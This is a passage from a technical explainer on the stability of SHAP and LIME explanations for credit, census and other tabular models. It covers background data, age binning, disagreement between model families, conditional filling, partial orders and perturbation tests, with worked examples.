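On German Credit and Diabetes, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did, although this varied between models. On ACS Income and Give Me Some Credit, redrawing the background changed them more. Hwang and colleagues point out that models trained on little data tend to vary more. Overlap between backgrounds may also contribute to this difference between datasets. Two random backgrounds of 100 records share about 32 records when drawn from Diabetes' 313 training records, but usually none when drawn from the 36,000 in Give Me Some Credit.

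A lender with few records would therefore underestimate the role of chance if it only reran SHAP, because retraining could also produce different reasons for the model's decisions. But if the lender has already refused an applicant, rerunning SHAP on the model that made the decision is the right check, because only that model matters to the applicant's case.

Hwang and colleagues compared explanations of confident predictions (at least 0.9 or at most 0.1) with explanations of uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, however, the rankings for confident predictions varied more for several kinds of model.

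The sum rule suggests a reason. Only 6.7 per cent of the borrowers in that dataset fell seriously behind, so the average prediction should be about 0.07. If the model gives a borrower 0.02, the SHAP scores of the ten features must add up to just −0.05. When the scores are that small, a slightly different background can easily reorder them. The researchers also suspect that closely spaced scores are the cause, but they didn't test this. Scores can be close enough to reorder even when a prediction is confident and far from the average. For the German Credit applicant, the model was 94 per cent sure, but the median scores of the four leading features were only 0.017 apart.

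### Larger and summarised backgrounds

Using more background records makes explanations more stable. For FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with different top-three lists fell from 49 per cent with 100 records to 19 per cent with 1,600. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) also found that SHAP scores and rankings for deep learning models become more stable as the background grows. It recommends using as many records as possible, perhaps the whole training set, after a trial with about 100 to estimate how much computation is needed.

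When the researchers used all 313 Diabetes training records as the background, the disagreement between runs fell to about zero. With eight features there are only 256 coalitions, so KernelSHAP could evaluate them all and no random sampling remained. German Credit has 16 features and 65,536 coalitions, of which KernelSHAP evaluated at most 1,024. Even with all 790 training records as the background, about 9 to 13 per cent of pairs for the two neural networks had different top-three lists. The 28 per cent in the table for German Credit therefore reflects the sampling of both background records and coalitions. The experiment can't separate the two effects because the seed did not control the choice of coalitions.

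For large problems, SHAP's documentation suggests reducing computation by summarising the background with k-means, which replaces each group of similar records with one representative. This made the reruns much more alike, but it also changed the explanations, because they were calculated against a slightly different background. Hwang and colleagues compared the top-three lists for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit with those from the full training set. The lists differed in 89 per cent of cases with k-means and in only 6 per cent with random records.

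KernelSHAP's default of selecting ten features causes further variation when a dataset has many features. On a heart arrhythmia dataset with 278 features, two runs for the same patient shared only about five of their ten selected features. The top-three lists differed in 78 to 84 per cent of pairs of runs, depending on the network and how the researchers chose the background. A score of zero therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model ignores a feature, because the next run may well select it.

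### Grouping ages into bins

Software that prepares data often replaces exact ages with age groups. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* tests how this affects LIME and SHAP, using Parv Patel's frozen random forest and 120 people from UCI Adult, the 1994 census dataset. Patel divided ages into three, five or ten bins, either of equal width or with roughly equal numbers of people (quantile bins). In each of these six conditions, Patel replaced every age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. LIME's own binning was off because it would have binned the ages in the unchanged condition too.

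Patel compared the resulting changes in the age score with each method's noise floor. For each person $i$, it takes the explanations of the unchanged data from different runs $r$ and $s$ and finds the typical difference in the age score:

$$\text{floor}_i=\operatorname*{median}_{r<s}\left|\phi_{i,\text{age}}^{(r)}-\phi_{i,\text{age}}^{(s)}\right|$$

Three SHAP runs give three pairs to compare per person, and five LIME runs give ten. The median difference between runs over the 120 people was 0.00036 for SHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. These numbers are in different units, but when Patel expressed each age score as a share of the total, LIME's reruns still differed about five times as much as SHAP's.

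With three bins of equal width, SHAP's age score typically changed by 0.0215, or 59 times its noise floor. The table lists the ratio of change to noise floor for each condition.

| Bins | SHAP: change divided by noise floor | LIME: change divided by noise floor |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, quantile | 17 | 1.15 |
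| 5, quantile | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, quantile | 2.4 | 0.10 |

SHAP's scores changed by more than its floor, the difference between two ordinary runs, in all six conditions. LIME's scores also changed in all six, but by more than its floor in only two. Without the floor, Patel could have reported six effects for LIME instead of two. LIME was also less consistent across repeats, with a standard deviation within each person's results 2.5 to 4.6 times that of SHAP.

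Binning can have an effect even when the ratio is below 1. Patel compared the binned and unbinned explanations at the same seed, so LIME used the same random draws for both and much of the noise cancelled out. The floor comes from comparing runs with different seeds, where the noise doesn't cancel. LIME's ratio of 0.06 therefore means that the effect was small compared with the variation an analyst would see between two separate runs.

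A change can also be trivial even when its ratio to the floor is high. With ten quantile bins, SHAP's age score moved by 0.0009, less than a tenth of a percentage point of probability, but this was 2.4 times the floor because the floor is so low.

The order of the features hardly changed. The median rank correlation between the binned and original explanations was about 0.979 or higher in every condition. With 12 features, 0.979 is what we get if one feature moves past two others and nothing else changes:

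$$1-\frac{6\,(2^2+1^2+1^2)}{12\,(12^2-1)}\approx0.979$$

The median overlap between the top-three feature lists was complete in all six conditions. But with the coarsest bins, age moved at least one place in the ranking for 80 per cent of people under SHAP and 62 per cent under LIME. Two LIME runs on unchanged data had a median rank correlation of 0.944, so rerunning LIME changed its ranking more than binning did.

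### What the bins do to the model's input

Binning changed the forest's inputs, although Patel never changed the forest itself. Three bins of equal width replace every age below about 41 with 29. With three quantile bins, the oldest group runs from 44 to 90, so an age of 45 becomes 67. The forest may well predict something different for a 67-year-old, and if it does, a faithful explanation should change too.

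For KernelSHAP, Patel proved that this is exactly what happens. The age in each of KernelSHAP's hybrids comes from either the person, $x$, or a background record, $b$, so it makes no difference whether the binning function $q$ acts before or after the mixing:

$$q\bigl(\text{hybrid}(x,b)\bigr)=\text{hybrid}\bigl(q(x),q(b)\bigr)$$

The SHAP chart for the 45-year-old is therefore the same as the one the original forest would give an otherwise identical 67-year-old if the ages in the background data were also binned. SHAP's large ratios can't be evidence that it is oversensitive to formatting, because the forest was responding to different ages.

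LIME, by contrast, fits its line to the exact ages of its artificial people, but the forest receives only the binned ages. The forest's output therefore changes in steps as age increases, and a straight line fitted across several steps may smooth them out. Patel also suggests that the sum rule could explain part of the gap between the methods. If binning changes the prediction, SHAP has to spread that change over the features, whereas LIME can absorb it in the constant term of its surrogate. Changes in SHAP's age score correlated with changes in the prediction (0.42 to 0.76), while LIME's hardly did (about 0.10). LIME's smaller response may therefore come from how it fits its line, and isn't good evidence that its explanations are more robust.

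Ordinary accuracy checks would have missed these changes. The predicted class changed for only 0.8 to 5.8 per cent of people. The probability that the forest ranks a random high earner above a random low earner was originally 0.9138 and never fell below 0.9097. LIME's median $R^2$ stayed at about 0.54. Yet 45 to 94 per cent of people kept the same predicted class while their SHAP age score changed by more than the 95th percentile of the differences between reruns.

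Explanations can change more when a data scientist also retrains the model on the binned data. Patel trained a second forest this way, and SHAP's age score changed by about twice as much as it had with the frozen forest and five bins. For *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025), Hwang, Bell and colleagues retrained XGBoost models on ACS Income with binned ages. Age moved by as much as 20 places in the ranking for some people, and where it had been the most important feature, it often dropped three to five places. The dataset has only eight features, but the ranking counts categories such as individual occupations as separate columns, which makes a move of 20 places possible. Retraining also produces a new model, which may really use age less.

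### Why the two experiments differ

Hwang and colleagues found that the top features changed between runs, while Patel found that the order of features stayed stable. The experiments varied different factors and used different models and data.

| | Hwang and colleagues | Patel |
|---|---|---|
| Main change between explanations | New background records | Age bins |
| Random draws in SHAP reruns | 100 background records, plus coalitions on German Credit | Coalitions only |
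| SHAP background | 100 records, redrawn | 40 people, kept the same |
| Models | Five kinds, including two neural networks | One random forest |
| Datasets | Four | One |
| How they summarise changes in the top three | Share of pairs that differ | Median overlap |

The background probably accounts for much of the difference, because a new background can shift every feature's score at once, while binning changes one feature directly. Patel used 40 background people and does not mention redrawing them, so the SHAP runs differed only in which 1,500 of the 4,096 possible coalitions they sampled. Those runs agreed closely, with a median rank correlation of 0.997.

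SHAP's noise floor in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* therefore leaves out the variation that Hwang and colleagues measured. In the linear loan model, the debt score varies between backgrounds of 40 with a standard deviation of about 0.016, which is more than 40 times Patel's floor. The forest might be steadier, but even if redrawing the background raised the floor only tenfold, to 0.0036, SHAP would clearly exceed it only in the two conditions with three bins. The "six of six" result accounts only for coalition noise, so an analyst who draws a new background for every chart shouldn't apply it to her own work.

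The results also look further apart than they are because of how they were summarised. A median overlap of 1.00 means only that at least half of the comparisons had identical top-three lists. In the FT-Transformer results, fewer than half of the pairs differed on each of the four datasets, so the median overlap would also have been 1.00 on each. In Patel's results, the top three could have changed for a sizeable minority of people despite the median of 1.00.

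Explanations often varied more for neural networks than for tree models, although this depended on the dataset. The largest changes in the top feature came from Give Me Some Credit, a dataset in which few borrowers fall behind. The explanations of Patel's forest might have been stable even with new backgrounds. The simplest way to find out would be to rerun them with several background sets of 40 people.

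### Settings to fix and report

The analyst should keep the following settings the same across the charts she compares, and report them with the results:

- The background set. She should save the actual records and state how many there are and how she chose them. To see how much the chart depends on them, she can redraw them several times and leave everything else alone.
- The number of samples and runs. According to SHAP's documentation, KernelSHAP's automatic setting uses 2,048 samples plus two per feature. LIME does not fix its random seed by default, so its chart changes from run to run. A fixed seed makes a chart reproducible, but the chart still depends on one random draw.
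- LIME's binning. With it on, Patel's median $R^2$ rose from about 0.54 to 0.62, but the explanations then described age groups instead of exact ages. If the data already contain age groups, LIME will bin them a second time.
- The output scale. A noise floor in log-odds can't serve as a yardstick for changes in probability, so the floor and the effect need the same scale.
- The grouping of categories. If smoking status occupies two columns, "smoker" and "non-smoker", an explanation can count the same fact twice. Hwang, Bell and colleagues add up the scores of such columns, while Patel gives the explainer a single column from the start. LIME treats any column that the user hasn't declared as categorical as a quantity, so it would sort occupation codes into quartiles.

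She should also note the software version, because defaults change. Patel used SHAP 0.54.1 but describes the default KernelSHAP had before version 0.47, which was automatic selection based on a statistical criterion. This doesn't affect the results, because selection was turned off, but anyone who relied on that description would get a different chart.

Five runs seem to be enough for most purposes. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that its estimates of how clearly LIME and SHAP separate pairs of features changed little with the number of runs, although on one dataset five runs made the features look somewhat further apart than they were. Five runs for one refused applicant would take less than a minute, since one KernelSHAP run over 9,000 borrowers took Hwang and colleagues about 24 hours on one graphics card, or roughly ten seconds per borrower.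 The analyst can then report each feature's median score, its range of ranks and how often it reached the top three, as in the table for the German Credit applicant.

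## Whether accurate models of different families give the same reasons

Charts explaining two models can differ for the same applicant even if the analyst fixes every setting, saves the background records and averages away the noise. Lenders usually train several models before choosing one, and the best few are often about equally accurate. If those models refuse the same applicant for different reasons, the reason the applicant hears depends on which model the lender happened to choose.

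### Two columns that always match

Return to the credit bureau whose flag ($b=1$) always matches a missed payment ($m=1$), with half of the lender's applicants having both. This time the lender has two models, and each ignores one of the columns:

$$f_A=0.2+0.4m,\qquad f_B=0.2+0.4b$$

Both models give 0.6 to every applicant with a missed payment and 0.2 to everyone else. The lender can't tell them apart by measuring accuracy, because they never differ on a real applicant.

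SHAP, as described so far, uses independent filling, meaning that it fills in absent features from background records without regard to the features it has already fixed. Model A's average prediction is 0.4. For an applicant with both the missed payment and the flag, fixing $m$ raises the average to 0.6, while fixing $b$ leaves it at 0.4 because model A doesn't use $b$. The missed payment therefore scores 0.2 and the flag scores zero. For model B, the flag scores 0.2 and the missed payment scores zero. LIME also distinguishes the models, because it scores unused columns at about zero.

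Conditional filling uses only the background records that match the features already fixed. Every record with a flag also has a missed payment, so fixing $b$ now raises model A's average to 0.6, and fixing $m$ afterwards adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_m=\phi_b=\tfrac12(0.6-0.4)+\tfrac12(0.6-0.6)=0.1$$

| How SHAP fills in absent features | Model A: missed payment, flag | Model B: missed payment, flag |
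|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.20, 0.00 | 0.00, 0.20 |
| Conditionally | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10 |

All four explanations satisfy the sum rule. If the bureau deletes this applicant's flag, model A still gives 0.6, while model B gives 0.2. But only the explanations that use independent filling show this difference.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on what the analyst wants to learn. Independent filling is true to the model because it credits only the columns that the model reads, while conditional filling also credits columns that merely carry information about the prediction, which makes it true to the data.

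When features are only partly correlated, conditional filling moves some of the credit between them. One of Chen and colleagues' examples is the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$, explained at a point where every feature equals 1 and every average is 0. Independent filling gives scores of 1, 2 and 3. If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are normally distributed with variance 1 and correlation $\rho$, conditional filling gives

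$$\phi_2=2+\frac{\rho}{2},\qquad \phi_3=3-\frac{\rho}{2}$$

so the two scores meet at 2.5 when the features are duplicates.

Chen and colleagues also trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US health survey to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. Independent filling gave body mass index a score of zero, while conditional filling gave it a nonzero score because it correlates with features the model does use. They point out that conditional filling could therefore reveal when a model relies indirectly on a sensitive attribute its builders left out, although an ordinary correlation analysis could do the same.

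Their loan experiment favours independent filling. They trained a logistic regression to predict default on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they set features to their average values one at a time, starting with the highest score, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much further when the scores came from independent filling. The result illustrates the argument more than it tests it, because in a linear model the independent score is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average, so no other order could have done better.

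Conditional filling did better when the aim was to learn about the world. The researchers used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional filling ranked more of those 40 genes near the top, since it can assign importance to a gene that the Lasso dropped. But a different regression, which spreads weight over correlated genes, achieved similar results with independent filling. That regression took seconds to fit, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours.

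Conditional filling also has defenders in finance. Sarpong and Commey describe a dispute in which Janzing and colleagues recommend independent filling for almost every use, because the conditional version confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues prefer conditional filling for risk management, because independent filling runs the model on cases that never occur and can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. The earlier example of applicants who don't exist showed that this is a real problem. For someone refused a loan, though, Chen and colleagues have the better argument, because changing a column the model ignores can't change the decision.

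The choice of filling method also affects whether two models can get different explanations. If the models give the same output for every real record, conditional filling gives them identical explanations, because it averages only over real records. Independent filling with the same background can give them different explanations, but only if their outputs differ on some of SHAP's hybrids. Models A and B give different outputs for the hybrid with a missed payment and no flag.

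### Five models on 24 datasets

Real models seldom match exactly. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose accuracy on a task nearly equals the best found. It is named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) traces the idea to the statistician Leo Breiman, who wrote in 2001 that many different models can perform one task well.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, measured how much such models agree on their reasons. This single-author preprint covers 24 datasets from areas such as health, finance and criminal justice, each with 4 to 856 features. Thackshanaramana trained a logistic regression and four tree models (a random forest and the boosted-tree models XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) on each dataset, using default settings and three random seeds, for a total of 360 trained models.

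The comparison covers only the test cases that all five models put in the same class, which were 68.3 per cent of cases on average. Thackshanaramana explained the tree models with TreeSHAP and the logistic regression with KernelSHAP, then calculated the rank correlation for each of the ten pairs of models. This produced 93,510 comparisons.

| Models compared | Mean rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Two kinds of boosted trees | 0.71 to 0.73 |
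| Random forest and boosted trees | 0.59 to 0.61 |
| Logistic regression and any tree model | 0.40 to 0.43 |

The overall mean correlation of explanations was 0.676 between tree models and 0.415 between tree models and logistic regression. In 35.4 per cent of all comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5, which Thackshanaramana calls the "Explanation Lottery". Agreement tended to be lower on datasets with more features. On those with over 50, the mean correlation between tree models and logistic regression was 0.287.

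A smaller comparison included neural networks:

| Families compared | Mean rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Neural and linear | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Neural networks agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with other families, so family doesn't fully explain the disagreement. Thackshanaramana admits this and suggests that networks trained from different starting points settle on different solutions. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) supports that suggestion. In its experiments, changing a network's starting weights often produced markedly different attributions, even when the models predicted the same class for the same input. Loosening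 the accuracy threshold to let more models into the set barely affected how much the models agreed.

Mitra and Gilpin (2023), in *A novel post-hoc explanation comparison metric and applications*, object that rank correlation treats a swap at the bottom of a list like a swap at the top. In a dataset with hundreds of features, many scores will be close to zero, and differences in their order can lower the correlation even when the main reasons are the same. Thackshanaramana therefore checked the top three features as well, and found that at least one differed in 76.8 per cent of pairs. Some of these differences might have appeared even without a change of model, since Hwang and colleagues often got a different top three for a single model just by redrawing the background.

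The most striking case is the Adult census dataset, which Thackshanaramana discusses although it is missing from the list of 24. XGBoost and logistic regression predicted the same income class for each of 200 people, but their top three features differed for 99.5 per cent of them. XGBoost relied mainly on marital status, relationship and occupation, and logistic regression on years of education, sex and age. The logistic regression charts would therefore alarm someone auditing the models for sex discrimination, but the XGBoost charts would not.

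However, these columns overlap. "Relationship" includes the categories "husband" and "wife", which reveal both sex and marriage, so the models may be using much the same information through different columns. XGBoost also relied more on features with many unordered categories, while logistic regression relied more on numbers and a category with two values. If Thackshanaramana gave each occupation a code number in a single column, logistic regression would have had to treat those codes as quantities, making occupation nearly useless to it. The preprint doesn't describe the coding, so the Adult result may partly reflect how the data were prepared.

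### What produces the gap

Thackshanaramana calls models "prediction-equivalent" when they choose the same class, but SHAP explains a score by dividing the gap between it and the average score among the features. A model that gives an applicant a 0.51 probability of default and one that gives 0.99 both predict default, but their gaps are very different. The five models also disagreed on the class of nearly a third of test cases, so they were different functions. Logistic regression averaged 79.2 per cent accuracy and XGBoost 82.7 per cent. Whether both belong in the same Rashomon set depends on the tolerance, which the preprint doesn't state.

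The output scale is another possible cause, because TreeSHAP's defaults differ between XGBoost (log-odds) and random forests (probabilities). The preprint doesn't report the scale, and mixing scales can reverse the order of the features even within one model. Suppose a logistic regression adds 10 to the log-odds of default for existing debts, which 80 per cent of applicants have, and 2 for a missed payment, which 20 per cent have, and that the two are unrelated. For an applicant with both and log-odds of 1, the SHAP scores are:

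| Scale | Existing debts | Missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Probability | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Even so, mixed scales probably didn't cause most of the gap. If Thackshanaramana kept the tree defaults and explained logistic regression in probabilities, the explanations for logistic regression and the random forest were on the same scale, but their agreement was the lowest of any pair, at 0.398. If the logistic regression explanations were in log-odds instead, they were on the same scale as XGBoost's, but agreement was still only 0.425.

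With LIME, the gap between families shrank to 0.078. Tree models agreed with each other about as much as before (0.658), but their agreement with logistic regression rose to 0.580. Thackshanaramana attributes this to LIME's linear surrogate smoothing out some of the differences between families. LIME also explains every model in probabilities and alters features in the same way for each, so part of SHAP's larger gap could come from using different settings for different models. The LIME test used only five datasets, and the preprint doesn't give SHAP's gap for those five. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) also found that LIME varied less between models than SHAP did. On a wine dataset, all 27 of its near-best models, from two families, had the same top feature.

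Thackshanaramana ran a further experiment on 20 datasets to rule out chance in training, using the same training records for every model. Two XGBoost models with different seeds had a rank correlation of exactly 1.000 on every dataset, while XGBoost and logistic regression averaged 0.369. The preprint treats this comparison as its central result. But XGBoost with default settings uses every record and every column for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. The two models were almost certainly identical, so a perfect correlation was to be expected. A fairer comparison would retrain XGBoost on different samples of the records. The correlation of 0.734 between XGBoost and LightGBM is also a more useful benchmark than 1.000, and 0.369 is still far below it.

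Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem. It traces the gap to interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another, and claims that trees and linear models will agree in the long run if the true pattern has none. The lender's step model is a counterexample. Its two effects simply add up:

$$0.1+0.6\,[d>0.4]+0.2m$$

Suppose this formula gives the true risk, debt ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and half of applicants have missed a payment, whatever their debt. A tree ensemble can learn the formula exactly. A linear model can't represent the step, and its best fit by least squares rises by 0.864 per unit of debt. For an applicant with a debt ratio of 0.5 and a missed payment, the two models give:

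| Model | Prediction | SHAP score for debt | SHAP score for missed payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree ensemble | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Best linear fit | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Both models predict default, but they rank the features in opposite orders. The same reversal occurs for everyone with a missed payment and a debt ratio between 0.4 and about 0.62, and more data would not remove it. So an analyst who finds no interactions in her data can't assume that different model families will give the same reasons.

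Some of the preprint's figures are also inconsistent. The accuracies listed for the 24 datasets average about 0.90, although no type of model averages more than 0.827. Its six average correlations between tree models have a mean of 0.660, not 0.676. The finding that boosted trees agree with each other more than with logistic regression is plausible and appears on 23 of the 24 datasets. However, the size of the gap needs an independent check.

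### A score for agreement between models

Thackshanaramana proposes an Explanation Reliability Score to tell practitioners when an explanation is stable. For one case $x$ and $k$ models that agree on its class, it is the average rank correlation $\rho$ over all pairs of explanations:

$$R(x)=\frac{2}{k(k-1)}\sum_{i<j}\rho\bigl(\phi_i(x),\phi_j(x)\bigr)$$

Under the proposal, a practitioner can report an explanation with confidence if $R$ is above 0.7, should call it tentative between 0.5 and 0.7, and should not treat any single explanation as definitive below 0.5. To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It agreed in 89.2 per cent of high-scoring cases and 34.1 per cent of low-scoring ones. Thackshanaramana used the same data to set the thresholds, so the results may be worse elsewhere, as the preprint acknowledges.

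The preprint's worked example is a defendant from the COMPAS data whom all five models class as high risk. It gives these weights for two of the models:

| Feature | XGBoost | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Prior convictions | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Age | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Charge degree | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Juvenile felonies | 0.11 | not listed |
| Sex | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Race | not listed | 0.05 |

According to the preprint, the rank correlation is 0.30. But the listed weights add up to 1 for each model, which leaves nothing for the unlisted features. If we rank those last, the squared differences in rank add up to 12 and the correlation is

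$$1-\frac{6\times12}{6\,(6^2-1)}\approx0.66$$

This pair is therefore well above the 0.5 cut-off. The top feature changes from prior convictions to age, but these are the top two features in both models.

$R$ also depends on which models the practitioner includes. With four tree models and one logistic regression, six of the ten pairs contain only trees. If the trees agreed perfectly with each other and had a correlation of only 0.3 with logistic regression, $R$ would be 0.72, high enough to report with confidence. Replacing two of the trees with linear models could bring $R$ below 0.5 for the same case, even though the explained model had not changed.

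The larger problem is that people may misread a low score as evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. For models A and B, the rank correlation with independent filling is −1, the worst possible value, yet both explanations are exactly right. Faithful explanations can disagree when they describe different models. Thackshanaramana accepts this for COMPAS, writing that neither explanation is wrong. A low $R$ is a reason to doubt that the top feature matters for borrowers in general, but not that it drove this particular model. A high $R$ doesn't establish faithfulness either, since all the explanations may share an error.

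### Reporting only what all good models support

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, make disagreement between models part of the explanation. They take every model $h$ in a family $\mathcal H$ whose average error $\hat L$ on the data is within a chosen tolerance,

$$\mathcal R(\mathcal H,\epsilon)=\{h\in\mathcal H:\hat L(h)\le\epsilon\}$$

and report that one feature matters more than another only if every model in this set agrees. They also drop any feature whose score is positive in some of the models and negative in others. The result is a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs of features unranked.

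They introduce the idea with five neural networks trained on artificial data in which two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, play exactly the same role. Four of the networks ranked $x_2$ above $x_1$, and the fifth, which was the second most accurate, ranked them the other way. Averaging the scores or the ranks wrongly puts $x_2$ first. The partial order does not rank the two against each other but places both above $x_3$, as all five networks did.

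Nobody can train every good model, so Laberge and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest SHAP scores that good random forests could give each feature. A forest's SHAP scores are the averages of its trees' scores. They trained 1,000 trees on the Adult data and considered every forest that contains at least 798 of them, a number chosen to keep the error rate at or below 17 per cent, about three points above the best. The lowest score that any of these forests can give a feature is the average of the 798 lowest tree scores, and the highest is the average of the 798 highest. For one person, the prediction ranged from 0.76 to 0.86 across the forests. Education ranked first and being married second in all of them, but the order of age, occupation and working hours varied.

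For a woman with a low prediction, the score for sex was close to zero in every forest. Laberge and colleagues suggest that a company she sued could argue in court that none of its models relied on gender. That goes too far, because any two of these forests share at least 596 trees, so they are bound to be similar, and the result doesn't cover other families. Sex was among the top three features in Thackshanaramana's logistic regression on the same census data. A model with a score near zero for sex could also still infer it from the category "wife".

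The researchers used a different family of models to study two defendants whose COMPAS scores ProPublica, a news organisation, had contrasted. A 22-year-old black man with no prior offences scored 6, while a 54-year-old white man with three prior offences scored 3. The best model they found attributed part of the gap to race. Some models with a loss up to 2 per cent above the minimum gave race the opposite sign, but all of them ranked age first. The researchers caution that their models used seven features to imitate a commercial system that uses 137.

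Requiring unanimity can discard many statements, because a statement is removed if even one model out of 1,000 contradicts it. At the tolerance chosen for Adult, the partial orders contained only 54 per cent of the statements that a single model would have given. Laberge and colleagues defend the rule partly because majority votes can contradict each other. Suppose three models rank debt, income and age in these orders: debt, income, age; income, age, debt; and age, debt, income. Two out of three then put debt above income, income above age, and age above debt. Laberge and colleagues admit that it is unclear how to choose the tolerance. The method also works only within one family at a time, and so far only for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests, so it can't yet compare a tree ensemble with a logistic regression.

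This approach works especially poorly with duplicate columns. Different columns matter in models A and B, so the partial order doesn't rank either column above the other, even though every good model of these data relies on the applicant's payment history. Laberge and colleagues avoided some of this problem in a study of house prices by keeping only one feature from each highly correlated pair. An analyst who scores the missed payment and the flag as one feature would find that the two models agree completely.

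### Combining explanations, and the model that decided

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond single-model XAI*, also propose averaging the explanations of several models. They use a random forest, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each case the most common class among the most similar training records. They apply a different attribution method to each model, scale each set of scores to the same overall length and average them. If one model predicts the opposite class, they first reverse the signs of its scores.

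They left out LIME and SHAP because both gave very different explanations for slightly altered copies of the same case. On Adult, the average rank correlation between those explanations was 0.18 for LIME and 0.14 for SHAP, compared with 0.85 for DeepLIFT, the method they chose for the neural network. The combined explanation had a stability of 0.75, between those of the least and most stable models.

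Vascotto and colleagues then tested whether explanations are more stable where the three models agree on the class. They measured the chance that a case on which the models agree has a more stable explanation than a case on which they don't, so 0.5 means no relationship. For the combined explanation, the result was about 0.6 on three datasets, 0.50 on a wine dataset and 0.92 on a cancer dataset. The cancer figure rests on only four cases of disagreement. The researchers call the work preliminary and note that opposing scores can cancel out. If a feature scores 0.2 in two models and −0.4 in the third, its average is zero, although all three models use it.

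Averaging the independent SHAP scores of models A and B gives the missed payment and the flag 0.1 each. Conditional filling gives the same scores for either model alone, and they are a fair summary of what the data can support. They also exactly explain a third model, $0.2+0.2m+0.2b$, which is the average of A and B, because the SHAP scores of an averaged model are the averages of the individual models' scores. A lender that decides by averaging its models can therefore average their SHAP charts, provided the output scale and background are the same. Vascotto and colleagues' combination is not guaranteed to explain the averaged model exactly, because it mixes three attribution methods.

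If the lender used model A alone, the averaged chart is misleading. It gives the flag half the credit, so the applicant might persuade the bureau to delete the flag and apply again, but model A would still return 0.6. Chen and colleagues argue that a refused applicant needs an explanation of the particular model the bank uses. The same objection applies to partial orders. In the COMPAS example, race contributed to the best model's prediction, but an explanation limited to unanimous statements would have left that out. If that model had made the decision, the defendant would not have learned the fact they most needed to know.

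Comparing models is more useful before the lender has chosen one. If A and B are equally accurate, the lender might prefer A because it can verify missed payments in its own records but can't verify the bureau's flags. Once A has refused someone, B's reasons are irrelevant to that decision.

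## Testing an explanation against the model's behaviour

To check whether a chart describes the model that refused the applicant, the analyst has to change a feature and see whether that model's prediction moves as the chart implies. This is a perturbation test, and comparing one model's reasons with another's can't replace it. In the loan example with two features, four predictions were enough to check every chart. With a real model, the analyst has to decide which features to change, how far to change them and what counts as a match, and each decision can affect which explanation passes.

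### Checks that need no correct answer

In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, Helge Spieker, Jørn Eirik Betten and Arnaud Gotlieb use metamorphic testing, a technique from software engineering, to check explanations. Engineers use it when they don't know a program's correct output but know how two outputs should relate. For example, nobody may know every flight from Oslo to Rome, but adding a filter for direct flights should never make the list of results longer. Similarly, nobody knows the correct explanation of a prediction, but a feature with a high score should affect the prediction more than a feature with a low one.

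The researchers trained 85 models from six families on each of two datasets. California Housing has 20,640 records with eight features, and the models predict median house values. Wine Quality has 1,599 red wines with eleven chemical measurements, and the models predict a tasting score. The researchers kept every model whose mean squared error was within 15 per cent of the best. That left 16 housing models, all boosted trees, and 27 wine models, of which 16 were forests and 11 boosted trees. They put all the features on the same scale, explained 50 test cases with SHAP and LIME, and shifted features by a fixed amount to check five relations:

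- A higher score should mean a larger response. If income scores higher than the age of the houses, shifting income should change the predicted value more than an equal shift in age does.
- Models with the same top feature should respond in the same direction. If two models both put income first and a rise in income raises one model's prediction, it should raise the other's.
- Models with different top features should have different sensitivities. If one model puts income first and another puts latitude first, the first should respond more to income and the second more to latitude.
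- A score near zero should mean almost no response. If population scores close to zero, changing it should leave both the prediction and the explanation roughly as they were.
- Responses should be in proportion to scores. If income scores twice as high as latitude, shifting income should move the prediction about twice as far.

| Result | Housing, SHAP | Housing, LIME | Wine, SHAP | Wine, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
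| Rank correlation between scores and responses | 0.626 | 0.711 | 0.290 | 0.313 |
| Highest-scoring feature fails to move the prediction more than the lowest | 6% | 6% | 26% | 20% |
| Same top feature, but different directions | 1% | 2% | 14% | 14% |
| Different top features, but sensitivities fail to match | 76% | 72% | 66% | too few cases |
| Features scored near zero that still have an effect | 33% | 30% | 28% | 26% |
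| Responses to the top two features out of proportion | 51% | 33% | 70% | 69% |

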